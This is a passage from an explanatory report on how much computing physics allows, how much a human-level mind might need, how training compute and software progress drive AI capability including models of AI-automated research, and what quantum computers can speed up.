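A machine can reach the bound in this sense and still be slow, because a gate that takes a microsecond needs an interaction energy of only 1.7 × 10^-28 joules. A quantum computer can take no more steps per joule than any other machine, so its advantage has to come from algorithms that need fewer steps.

### When exponential growth would meet the limits

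Physicists have published very different estimates of how long computing could keep growing exponentially before it met a physical limit, because they were measuring different things.

| Estimate | What reaches its limit | Growth still to come | Doublings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, quoting Levitin | operations per unit of energy | 10^16 | 53 | 75–80 years from 2009 |
| Lloyd | a one-kilogram computer | 10^40 | 133 | 250 years from 2000 |
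| Krauss and Starkman | all future computing | 10^120 | 400 | 600 years |

The shortest estimate comes from an interview in ABC News' *Computers to Get Faster Only for 75 More Years* (2009) and does not appear in Levitin and Toffoli's paper. According to the article, a perfect quantum computer would do ten quadrillion times as many operations per second for each unit of energy as the fastest processors of the day. Closing that gap would take 53 doublings, or about 80 years at one doubling every 18 months.

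Lloyd's gap is much wider because he counted the rest energy of the whole machine, and an ordinary computer uses almost none of it. He also assumed slower doubling, once every two years. He called it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long.

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated how much information a civilisation could ever process, rather than how fast a machine could run. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, distant matter eventually moves permanently out of reach. They imagined machines spreading outwards at nearly the speed of light, turning matter into radiation and sending it home. This could collect about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

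An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, and cooling a computer below it takes a constant supply of energy. Krauss and Starkman divided the energy that a computer could collect by the Landauer limit at that temperature and got 1.35 × 10^120 bits. The Landauer limit doesn't apply to reversible steps, but they got the same number by calculating how many bits the collected energy could store.

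Their estimate of 600 years matches 400 doublings, one every 18 months, starting from a single bit. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips could perform about 10^30 operations in a year. Starting from that figure, doubling at the same rate would reach the limit in roughly 450 years.

These dates depend heavily on the doubling time. If it were 2.6 years, as Koomey found for energy efficiency after 2000, Levitin's 53 doublings would take about 138 years instead of 80. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, told ABC News that even 75 years was extremely optimistic and that Moore's law probably wouldn't last more than 20 years. Ho and colleagues' best guess for conventional chips leaves room for fewer than eight doublings of efficiency beyond the H100, which supports Aaronson more than Levitin.

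## How many operations per second would a human-level mind need?

Physics allows machines far faster than any that exist. The first premise of the hardware argument is R, the speed a human-level mind would need. Nobody can measure R directly, because a brain does not carry out floating-point operations. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) therefore asks what speed would be enough to do every mental task a brain does, given the right software. He compares this to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but a better design might need far fewer.

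Published estimates run from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second, mostly because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's detail a computer has to reproduce. Nearly all of the estimates assume that thinking makes no use of quantum effects, an assumption that Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff dispute.

### Scaling up from the eye

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robots already had programs that did similar work.

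1. A million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
2. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections.
3. A robot's vision program takes about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14.

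Moravec found some support for his estimate in chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, analysed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer doing 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. This is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The support is weak because nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply.

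The fourth step could have used a different ratio. Carlsmith notes that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons (nerve cells) as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Even the size ratio is uncertain, because published weights for the retina differ twentyfold. Depending on the ratio chosen, Moravec's method gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second.

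The third step leaves out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion, adapting to changing light and suppressing vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, and scaling them up to the brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives these numbers little weight. One of the networks uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s on a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about twice what an image classifier needs to classify ten much larger images a second, so it may be wasteful. But the retina learns less than the rest of the brain and its signals flow mostly one way, so a method based on it could miss something that takes a lot of computation.

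Moravec's total allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumed efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons at once. Some evidence supports this shortcut. In recordings that Carlsmith cites, about ten variables described the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons.

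### Counting signals

Bostrom's 1998 figure of 10^17 operations per second is the product of 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal, rounded down from 2.5 × 10^17. He left out the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions, because they carry little information compared with the pattern of synapses. He also simplified how a neuron combines its inputs over time. He thought the true figure could not be much higher than 10^17 and might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often fire together so that their signal is detectable above the noise.

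Bostrom's signal rate is probably too high. Carlsmith reports a 2010 estimate by Rahul Sarpeshkar of five signals per second at each of 2.4 × 10^14 synapses. That is 1.2 × 10^15 signals per second in the whole brain, about a fortieth of Bostrom's number.

A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith compared the cost of several models, each applied to 10^11 neurons.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
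|---|---|
| One simple threshold operation every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many firing patterns | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for currents through the cell membrane | 10^17 |
| A neural network trained to imitate a detailed cell model | 10^21 |
| The detailed cell model itself (very rough) | 10^24 |

He thinks the third model is more than enough, and he estimates the same range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, for the signals at synapses. In his view, learning probably adds little because many of the changes involved are slow. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of the spines that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He consulted more than thirty experts, but warns that those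 willing to talk may have favoured low figures.

Counting small parts can also overstate the requirement. Carlsmith applied the method to the V100, an older NVIDIA chip with 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know what the transistors were for, and counted one operation per transistor per tick, would get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual speed of about 10^14 FLOP/s.

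AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* estimates how many connections the brain's signals cross each second, and assumes the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a handful of computers. The result is between 9 × 10^15 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This range depends partly on which computers are used, because a machine that does more arithmetic for each number it moves would give a higher figure for the same brain.

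### Simulating the cells themselves

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set a stricter goal. Engineers would scan a particular brain and build a software model that behaves like the original because its internal workings match. The required speed is the number of parts in the model, times the operations per part per time step, times the number of time steps per second.

| What the computer keeps track of | FLOP/s | Memory in terabytes |
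|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| The firing of each neuron and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Voltages and currents in each part of a cell | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| Every single molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

The second row should probably be 10^19. As Carlsmith noticed, that is the product of the row's listed inputs, which are 10^15 connections, ten operations each and 1,000 steps per second. The last row is high mainly because molecules move so quickly that the program would need 10^15 steps to simulate each second of brain activity. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram solid computer, with an atomic nucleus for every bit, would be a thousand times too slow.

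Which row is enough depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that a system's behavior at one level doesn't depend on the small details below it. An engineer can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the currents in its wires, because small variations in current don't change the bits. Turbulent water lacks this separation, since small eddies alter large ones. If the brain has scale separation, an emulation can leave out everything below some level of detail; otherwise, emulation will not work. At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants, a group already interested in brain emulation, expected the necessary level to lie between single neurons and the chemistry inside them, which corresponds to 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

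Early simulations fell between these rows. The Blue Brain project, launched in Switzerland in 2005, planned to model a column of cortex with 10,000 realistically shaped neurons and up to 10^8 synapses on a machine doing 2.28 × 10^13 FLOP/s. In a postscript to his forecast, Bostrom put a whole brain at this level of detail at about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a hundred times his earlier upper estimate. That corresponds to a million columns, or 10^10 neurons, which is only a tenth of the 10^11 he had counted in 1998.

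Memory has been as much of an obstacle as speed. Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the second neuron model in Carlsmith's comparison, ran a brain-scale simulation but did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every time step.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report substantial progress since 2008 in recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and running emulations. But in one map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, described in the LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, experts spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's errors. At that rate, mapping a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours of work, though better software is rapidly cutting the time. A wiring map also doesn't show how each cell responds to its inputs. Asimov Press' *Building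 Brains on a Computer* argues that a viable emulation must also model some cells other than neurons and the systems that modulate brain activity, both of which simple models of firing neurons leave out.

### The energy ceiling

The brain runs on about 20 watts at 310 kelvin. Erasing a bit at that temperature releases at least 3.0 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Sandberg's 2016 limit of 1.6 × 10^22 is higher because he used less than half the correct energy per bit. If each floating-point operation erased a thousand bits, as assumed earlier for chips, the limit would be 7 × 10^18 operations per second.

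Carlsmith thinks a computer probably wouldn't need more speed than this kind of limit suggests, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. The limit applies to what the brain erases, and a computer might need more steps to imitate a process than the brain needs to carry it out. For example, two electric currents that flow into the same wire add up without any logic gates, while a digital chip needs many gates to add two numbers. Simulating every molecule in the brain would take more than 10^21 operations for each bit the brain could erase. Nearly all of those operations would reproduce motions that happen in the brain anyway.

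Neurons seem to run far below the ceiling. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that cells and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy per bit. Dividing the ceiling by those factors leaves roughly 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 bits per second, close to the range found by counting signals. The agreement is only rough because a bit is not a floating-point operation, but it makes a requirement far above 10^17 operations per second less plausible.

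In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) assumes the brain does 10^16 calculations per second on about 10 watts, or 10^-15 joules per calculation. He concludes that physics doesn't rule out an affordable device with the same performance. An H100 uses 350 times as much energy for an 8-bit operation. Ho and colleagues' best guess is that ordinary chips can still improve by a factor of about 207, which would close most of that gap.

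### A yottaflop measured in brains

If each brain performs 10^15 operations per second, a yottaflop equals a billion brains. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 gives between 100 billion and 10 million brains. A yottaflop could run a million brain emulations if each needed 10^18 operations per second. If an emulation had to include the chemistry inside cells, a yottaflop could run only one, at a tenth of the brain's natural speed. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 total 40 zettaflops, which equals 40 million brains at 10^15 each.

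These comparisons use 8-bit operations, which seems reasonable for estimates based on counting signals, since Bostrom allowed only five bits per signal. Solving equations for membrane currents may require more bits per number, and the yottaflop would then be enough to simulate fewer brains.

Memory reduces the number of brains much further. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes per brain. A single H100 is fast enough for about two brains at 10^15 operations per second each, but 1,250 H100s would be needed to hold one brain in their own memory. A yottaflop of H100s has about 4 × 10^19 bytes, enough for 400,000 brains instead of the billion its speed would allow. Copies of one mind could share memory until they began to learn different things. Cheaper memory outside the chips could also hold more brains, but it would be slower to reach.

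### The old forecasts and the machines that came

| Forecast | Operations per second | Expected | What came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, fastest machine | 10^14 | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, fastest machine | 10^17 | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| Moravec, for $1,000 | 10^14 | 2020s | about 7 × 10^13 in 2023, at the price of an H100 |
| Kurzweil, for $1,000 | 2 × 10^16 | about 2023 | about 3 × 10^13 in 2025, at the cost of Colossus |
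| Sandberg and Bostrom, for $1 million | 10^18 | 2019 or 2042 | about $35 million in 2025, at the cost of Colossus |

Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, assumed a doubling time of two years, longer than in his 1998 forecast, and still expected a supercomputer to pass 10^17 operations per second before 2019. One did so a year early. He was slightly too optimistic about IBM's Blue Gene, expecting it to exceed 10^15 around 2005. Blue Gene/L, the version running in October of that year, had reached 2.6 × 10^14.

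Moravec's forecast about speed has more or less come true, if an 8-bit operation counts as an instruction. Google, which designs its own chips, was already getting about 4.5 × 10^14 operations per second for $1,000 in late 2024. This comparison overstates his accuracy, because AI chips are specialised. He rated Deep Blue at only a billion instructions per second for general work, a three-thousandth of its rating for chess. He also expected memory to keep pace with speed, but it has fallen far behind. At the H100's price, $1,000 buys less than 3 gigabytes of the chip's memory, and his machine needs 100,000 gigabytes.

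Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by assuming 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. If he had used Moravec's estimate of 10^14, his forecast would have been off by a factor of less than four instead of 700, so most of the difference between the two forecasts comes from their estimates of the brain. If speed per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, $1,000 will buy Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in about 2049.

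Sandberg and Bostrom based their earlier date on the past fall in supercomputer prices and their later date on the past fall in ordinary computer prices. If prices kept falling at the recent rate, 10^18 operations per second would cost $1 million in about 2038, much closer to the later date.

None of these machines has led to an emulated human brain. In 1998 Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles to copy them by 2012, but in 2020 Carlsmith found no agreed model of how the brain learns. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is the clearest case of missing knowledge holding back emulation. Biologists published a map of its neurons' connections in 1986. Simulating 302 neurons with Hodgkin and Huxley's equations takes about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, and the Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 had a peak speed nearly five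 times as high. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, because researchers didn't know enough about how the cells respond.

Fast hardware made large artificial neural networks possible. Asimov Press compares these to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers. Engineers can build such a network without understanding the brain, but they need to train it, and none of the brain estimates includes the operations used in training. Training an image classifier that Carlsmith cites took about 10^19 operations, a billion times the roughly 10^10 it used to classify a picture.

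A brain also takes years to train. At 10^15 operations per second, thirty years would take about 10^24 operations, which Colossus could do in about 80 minutes at its peak 16-bit speed. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, companies already have enough raw speed to run a human lifetime of learning on a machine, but nobody knows how to make a machine learn as the brain does.

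## Does more computing speed make machines more intelligent?

Faster hardware doesn't by itself make an AI model more capable. If a company moves a finished model to a chip ten times as fast, it gets the same answers in a tenth of the time. The model becomes more capable only if the company uses the extra operations, for instance to train a bigger version, train on more text, or let the model reason for longer before it answers. The hardware argument therefore works only if the software for a human-level mind is developed soon after machines become fast enough to run it.

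In training, the total number of operations matters more than the speed, but speed limits that number because companies will wait months for a model, not decades. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Colossus could do them in 28 hours at its peak 16-bit speed, while the Cray-2 of 1985 would have needed more than 300 million years.

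### What a thousandfold increase buys

Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and their loss measures how badly they predict. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as training grows. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, derived the best-known one from over 400 training runs at the AI laboratory DeepMind:

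loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can always know the next word. The other two terms are the errors from too few weights and too little text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that N and D should grow at about the same rate.

With a thousand times as many operations, N and D each grow by a factor of the square root of 1,000, or 31.6. The 2022 paper gave α as 0.34 and β as 0.28. The error from limited size therefore shrinks by a factor of 31.6^0.34, or 3.2, and the error from limited text by a factor of 31.6^0.28, or 2.6.

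In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues corrected those exponents. They reconstructed 240 of the runs from the coloured dots in a published figure and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The program that searched for the best exponents had stopped too early, and rounding had made the fit worse. With the corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, the two errors shrink 3.3-fold and 3.5-fold. A second reconstruction, in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), supports increasing model size and data equally, but puts the uncertainty about the best split at more than forty times what the 2022 paper reported.

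To test the law, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.97, which means its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 7.2 equally likely tokens. A thousand times more computing would reduce the 7.2 to 6.4, and unlimited computing and text would reduce it only to 6.2.

Such small changes in loss can go with large changes in ability. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, used as many operations as Chinchilla but had four times as many weights and trained on about a quarter of the text. By the corrected formula, Gopher's loss is only about 1% higher than Chinchilla's, yet on exam questions in 57 subjects Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. The improvement came from using the same amount of computing to train a smaller model on more text.

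The common rule of 20 training tokens per weight comes from Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that companies often train small models on far more text than the rule recommends because small models cost less to run.

### Larger training runs, and a smaller one

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. This is 25 times as many as GPT-4 took, an increase of about fourfold a year.

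Until GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed around 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though it performed better on many useful tasks.

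Most of the computing used to train a language model once went to pre-training, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. Post-training, which adapts the model to the tasks people want it to do, took about a hundredth as much. In late 2024 researchers found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this let a company cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one that cost $200 million to pre-train.

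OpenAI probably couldn't have applied the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size in time, because that would have taken more experiments and more specially prepared data. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary, because companies could expand post-training about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at a hundredth the size of pre-training would match it after eight months.

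GPT-5 is therefore only weak evidence that computing has stopped mattering, but it is stronger evidence that the size of the final training run is a poor guide to ability. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and did not clearly perform better than they did.

The final training run is also a small part of the computing used to develop a model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went into experiments. Its spending on all research computing was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI therefore probably used more computing to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

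### How fast the software improves

Researchers measure software progress by how much less training compute a given level of ability requires each year. In 2024 Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI estimated that this requirement fell about threefold a year, based on pre-training from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found a higher rate with a different method, but described it as broadly consistent with earlier work.

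The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, got a much higher figure. For each level of ability, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any before. The median line gives a 16-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The post forecasts a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

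Part of the gap comes from measuring different things. MIRI's figure includes post-training and covers a period when post-training improved quickly. It also measures the computing needed to match an ability that some model already has, which can be small because a small model can learn from a larger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. This method isn't available to a company trying to do something no model has done.

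The data are also thin. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho notes that fitting lines through a handful of models has sometimes produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. He also acknowledges a criticism that one of his papers may have overestimated the rate by up to a factor of nine. His best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

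Some of what looks like better software may be the effect of more hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimate that pre-training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They retrained small models, leaving out one of the period's main inventions each time, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. When they included inventions they hadn't tested, they could still explain less than a hundredfold gain.

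Much of the rest seems to come from inventions that help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Part of the transformer's benefit therefore appeared only as companies bought more chips. The evidence at full scale is indirect, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23.

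### Capability in 2025 and 2026

A single test rarely stays useful long enough to show a trend, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined results from 38 tests and 179 models by assigning each model a capability and each test a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty is predicted to score 50%, and the predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Because some of the same models were given different tests, the method can compare models that were never given the same test.

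The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method with rescaled numbers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for OpenAI's September 2026 model. Scores rose about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to the September 2026 model.

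METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR had measured at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

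METR warned, however, that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Its chart therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down beyond that point. The two measures otherwise agree fairly well. In Ho, Denain and colleagues' data, the capability scale explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

### How much of the gain belongs to hardware?

The gains from more computing and better software multiply. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and better software cuts the compute needed for the same result to a third, the effect is like having twelve times as much computing. The slides of *AI accelerating AI progress*, a talk on the causes of recent gains, divide the fourfold growth into 3-fold from higher spending and 1.3-fold from cheaper computing. Because these factors multiply, each cause's share of the total is calculated using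 logarithms.

| Software improvement per year | Share due to more computing | Part of that due to cheaper computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 67% | 13% |
| 3-fold | 56% | 11% |
| 10-fold | 38% | 7% |
| 50-fold | 26% | 5% |

The range of software rates covers Ho's 80% interval and the older threefold estimate. Across that range, cheaper computing accounts for at most about an eighth of the gain.

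We can't tell from the capability index which row is right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the index rises 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, fourfold more computing and threefold better software each year would add 16 points a year. Tenfold better software each year, with no growth in training compute, would add 15. Both are close to the recent rate.

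The shares are also accurate only if software would have improved just as much on smaller machines. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the gain credited to software would disappear without the larger machines, so the gain can't be divided exactly.

### Would faster chips bring advanced AI sooner?

People who regard computing as the main driver of progress can point out that the index rises steadily with it, by 15 points for each tenfold increase. If chips suddenly became ten times as fast for the same price, the gain would equal about a year of recent progress. It could be larger, because researchers would also run ten times as many experiments. It could be smaller if some of the 15 points come from better software, which newer models tend to have along with more computing.

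Others think data is the real limit. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Companies have replaced raw web pages with filtered text, text written by other models, and practice tasks that a computer can mark. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. Ho finds Millidge's argument persuasive, partly because models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

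The corrected Chinchilla formula shows how a shortage of text would weaken the effect of faster chips. If the text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the data error never shrinks, and even a model with unlimited weights has a loss of 1.89. A thousandfold increase in computing, divided between weights and text, lowers the loss further, to 1.86. But Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that most new algorithms let a model learn more from the same text. If so, data need not become a limit.

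Good ideas are also slow to find. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that their 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR roughly estimates that each 1% gain took 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, most of them spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the result further, and they contributed little.

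Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such AI agents to robots that can pick the low apples but leave the high ones for people. Extra computing adds more robots, but it doesn't necessarily help them reach higher.

### If AI does the research

AI could remove the shortage of ideas by doing the research itself. Better algorithms would make more capable models, which would find even better algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if software improvements alone could sustain this loop, limits on hardware would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

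Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the loop must be to speed up by itself, with no growth in computing or staff. They multiply three effects, and the product must be greater than 1:

1. Research improves algorithms. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assign this effect a strength of 1.
2. Better algorithms raise capability. If they work like extra computing, the strength is 6.5 index points per factor of e.
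3. More capable models increase research. Almost nobody has measured this effect.

The third effect must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear benefit, and 16 successive increases of 9% multiply productivity by about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but also that the benefit per point is growing.

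The conclusion depends heavily on the disputed rate of software progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the first effect becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even the top of that range, a doubling over 16 points, is about 4% per point, which is below the threshold at either rate of software progress.

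AI companies are using their models more in research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The effect on output appears more modest. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

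Automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If a model thinks of ideas a hundred times as fast but has the same chips to test them on, most ideas have to wait. Nobody knows how much a laboratory could make up for this by choosing its experiments better. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in wages and computing prices, but their results were inconclusive.

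New algorithms might also be useful only on larger machines. Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme version of Gundlach and colleagues' finding, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. In this model, once efficiency exceeds compute, even unlimited new algorithms would add nothing until the company bought more chips.

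METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, finds no overwhelming evidence for any one of these bottlenecks and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The acceleration could be narrow, however. A computer can check a proof or time a program by itself, so models can practise such tasks as fast as the chips allow. Cunningham and colleagues expect slower progress in messier work, where success is harder to verify.

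## What can a quantum computer do faster, and when does it pay?

A quantum computer's steps are far slower than a conventional chip's, so it can finish a task sooner only by taking fewer steps. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a US National Quantum Initiative workshop report, says present quantum technology is unlikely to match a chip's step rate.

### Two qubits and a lock

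An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A qubit has a weight for each, and a pair of qubits has four weights, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. The weights can be negative or complex. Measuring the pair gives one of the four results at random and destroys the other weights. The probability of each result is the square of its weight's size. Gates change the weights without measuring anything. For instance, a Hadamard gate gives 0 and 1 equal weights in a qubit that was certain to be 0.

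Suppose a lock opens to one of the four two-bit codes, and the right one is 10. The quantum computer has a circuit that checks codes by flipping the sign of the right code's weight.

| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with both qubits at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apply a Hadamard gate to each | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Check the codes | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| Reflect about the average | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

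The last step replaces each weight with twice the average weight minus that weight. The average is ¼, so the wrong codes drop to ½ − ½ = 0 and the right one rises to ½ + ½ = 1. Measuring the qubits now always gives the right code, 10. This takes one check, while trying the codes one by one takes 2.25 on average.

The check acts on all four codes together, which people often describe as trying all the answers at once. But measuring straight after the check returns a random code, because −½ and ½ both square to ¼. The gain comes from interference, the cancelling and reinforcing of weights in the last step. For most problems, nobody knows a sequence of gates that makes the wrong answers cancel.

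Measurement also limits how much information a quantum computer can output. In 1973 Alexander Holevo proved that nobody can read more than n bits out of n qubits. Three hundred qubits have 2^300 weights, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but they yield at most 300 bits.

### Which problems have a speedup

| Task | Steps on an ordinary computer | Steps on a quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
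| Simulating n interacting quantum particles | about 2^n | a power of n |
| Factoring an n-bit number | nearly exponential in n | about n³ |
| Searching N items with no order | N | √N |
| Finding whether N bits contain an even number of 1s | N | N/2 |
| Sorting N items by comparing them | N log N | N log N |

The speedup in the first row comes from the number of weights. Fifty particles with two states each have 2^50 joint weights, which would fill the memory of about 110,000 H100s at eight bytes per weight. Each extra particle doubles the memory needed, while a quantum computer needs only one more qubit. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) notes that finding a system's lowest-energy state is probably hard even for quantum computers. Cooling the system to a local minimum, a state whose energy no small change can lower, is easy for quantum computers but hard for ordinary ones if a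 widely held conjecture is true.

Peter Shor found the factoring method in 1994. It turns factoring into the search for a repeating pattern, as the number 15 shows:

1. Divide the powers of 7 by 15 and note the remainders: 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7, 4, 13, 1 again. The pattern repeats every four powers.
2. Take 7 to half that period, which is 7² = 49.
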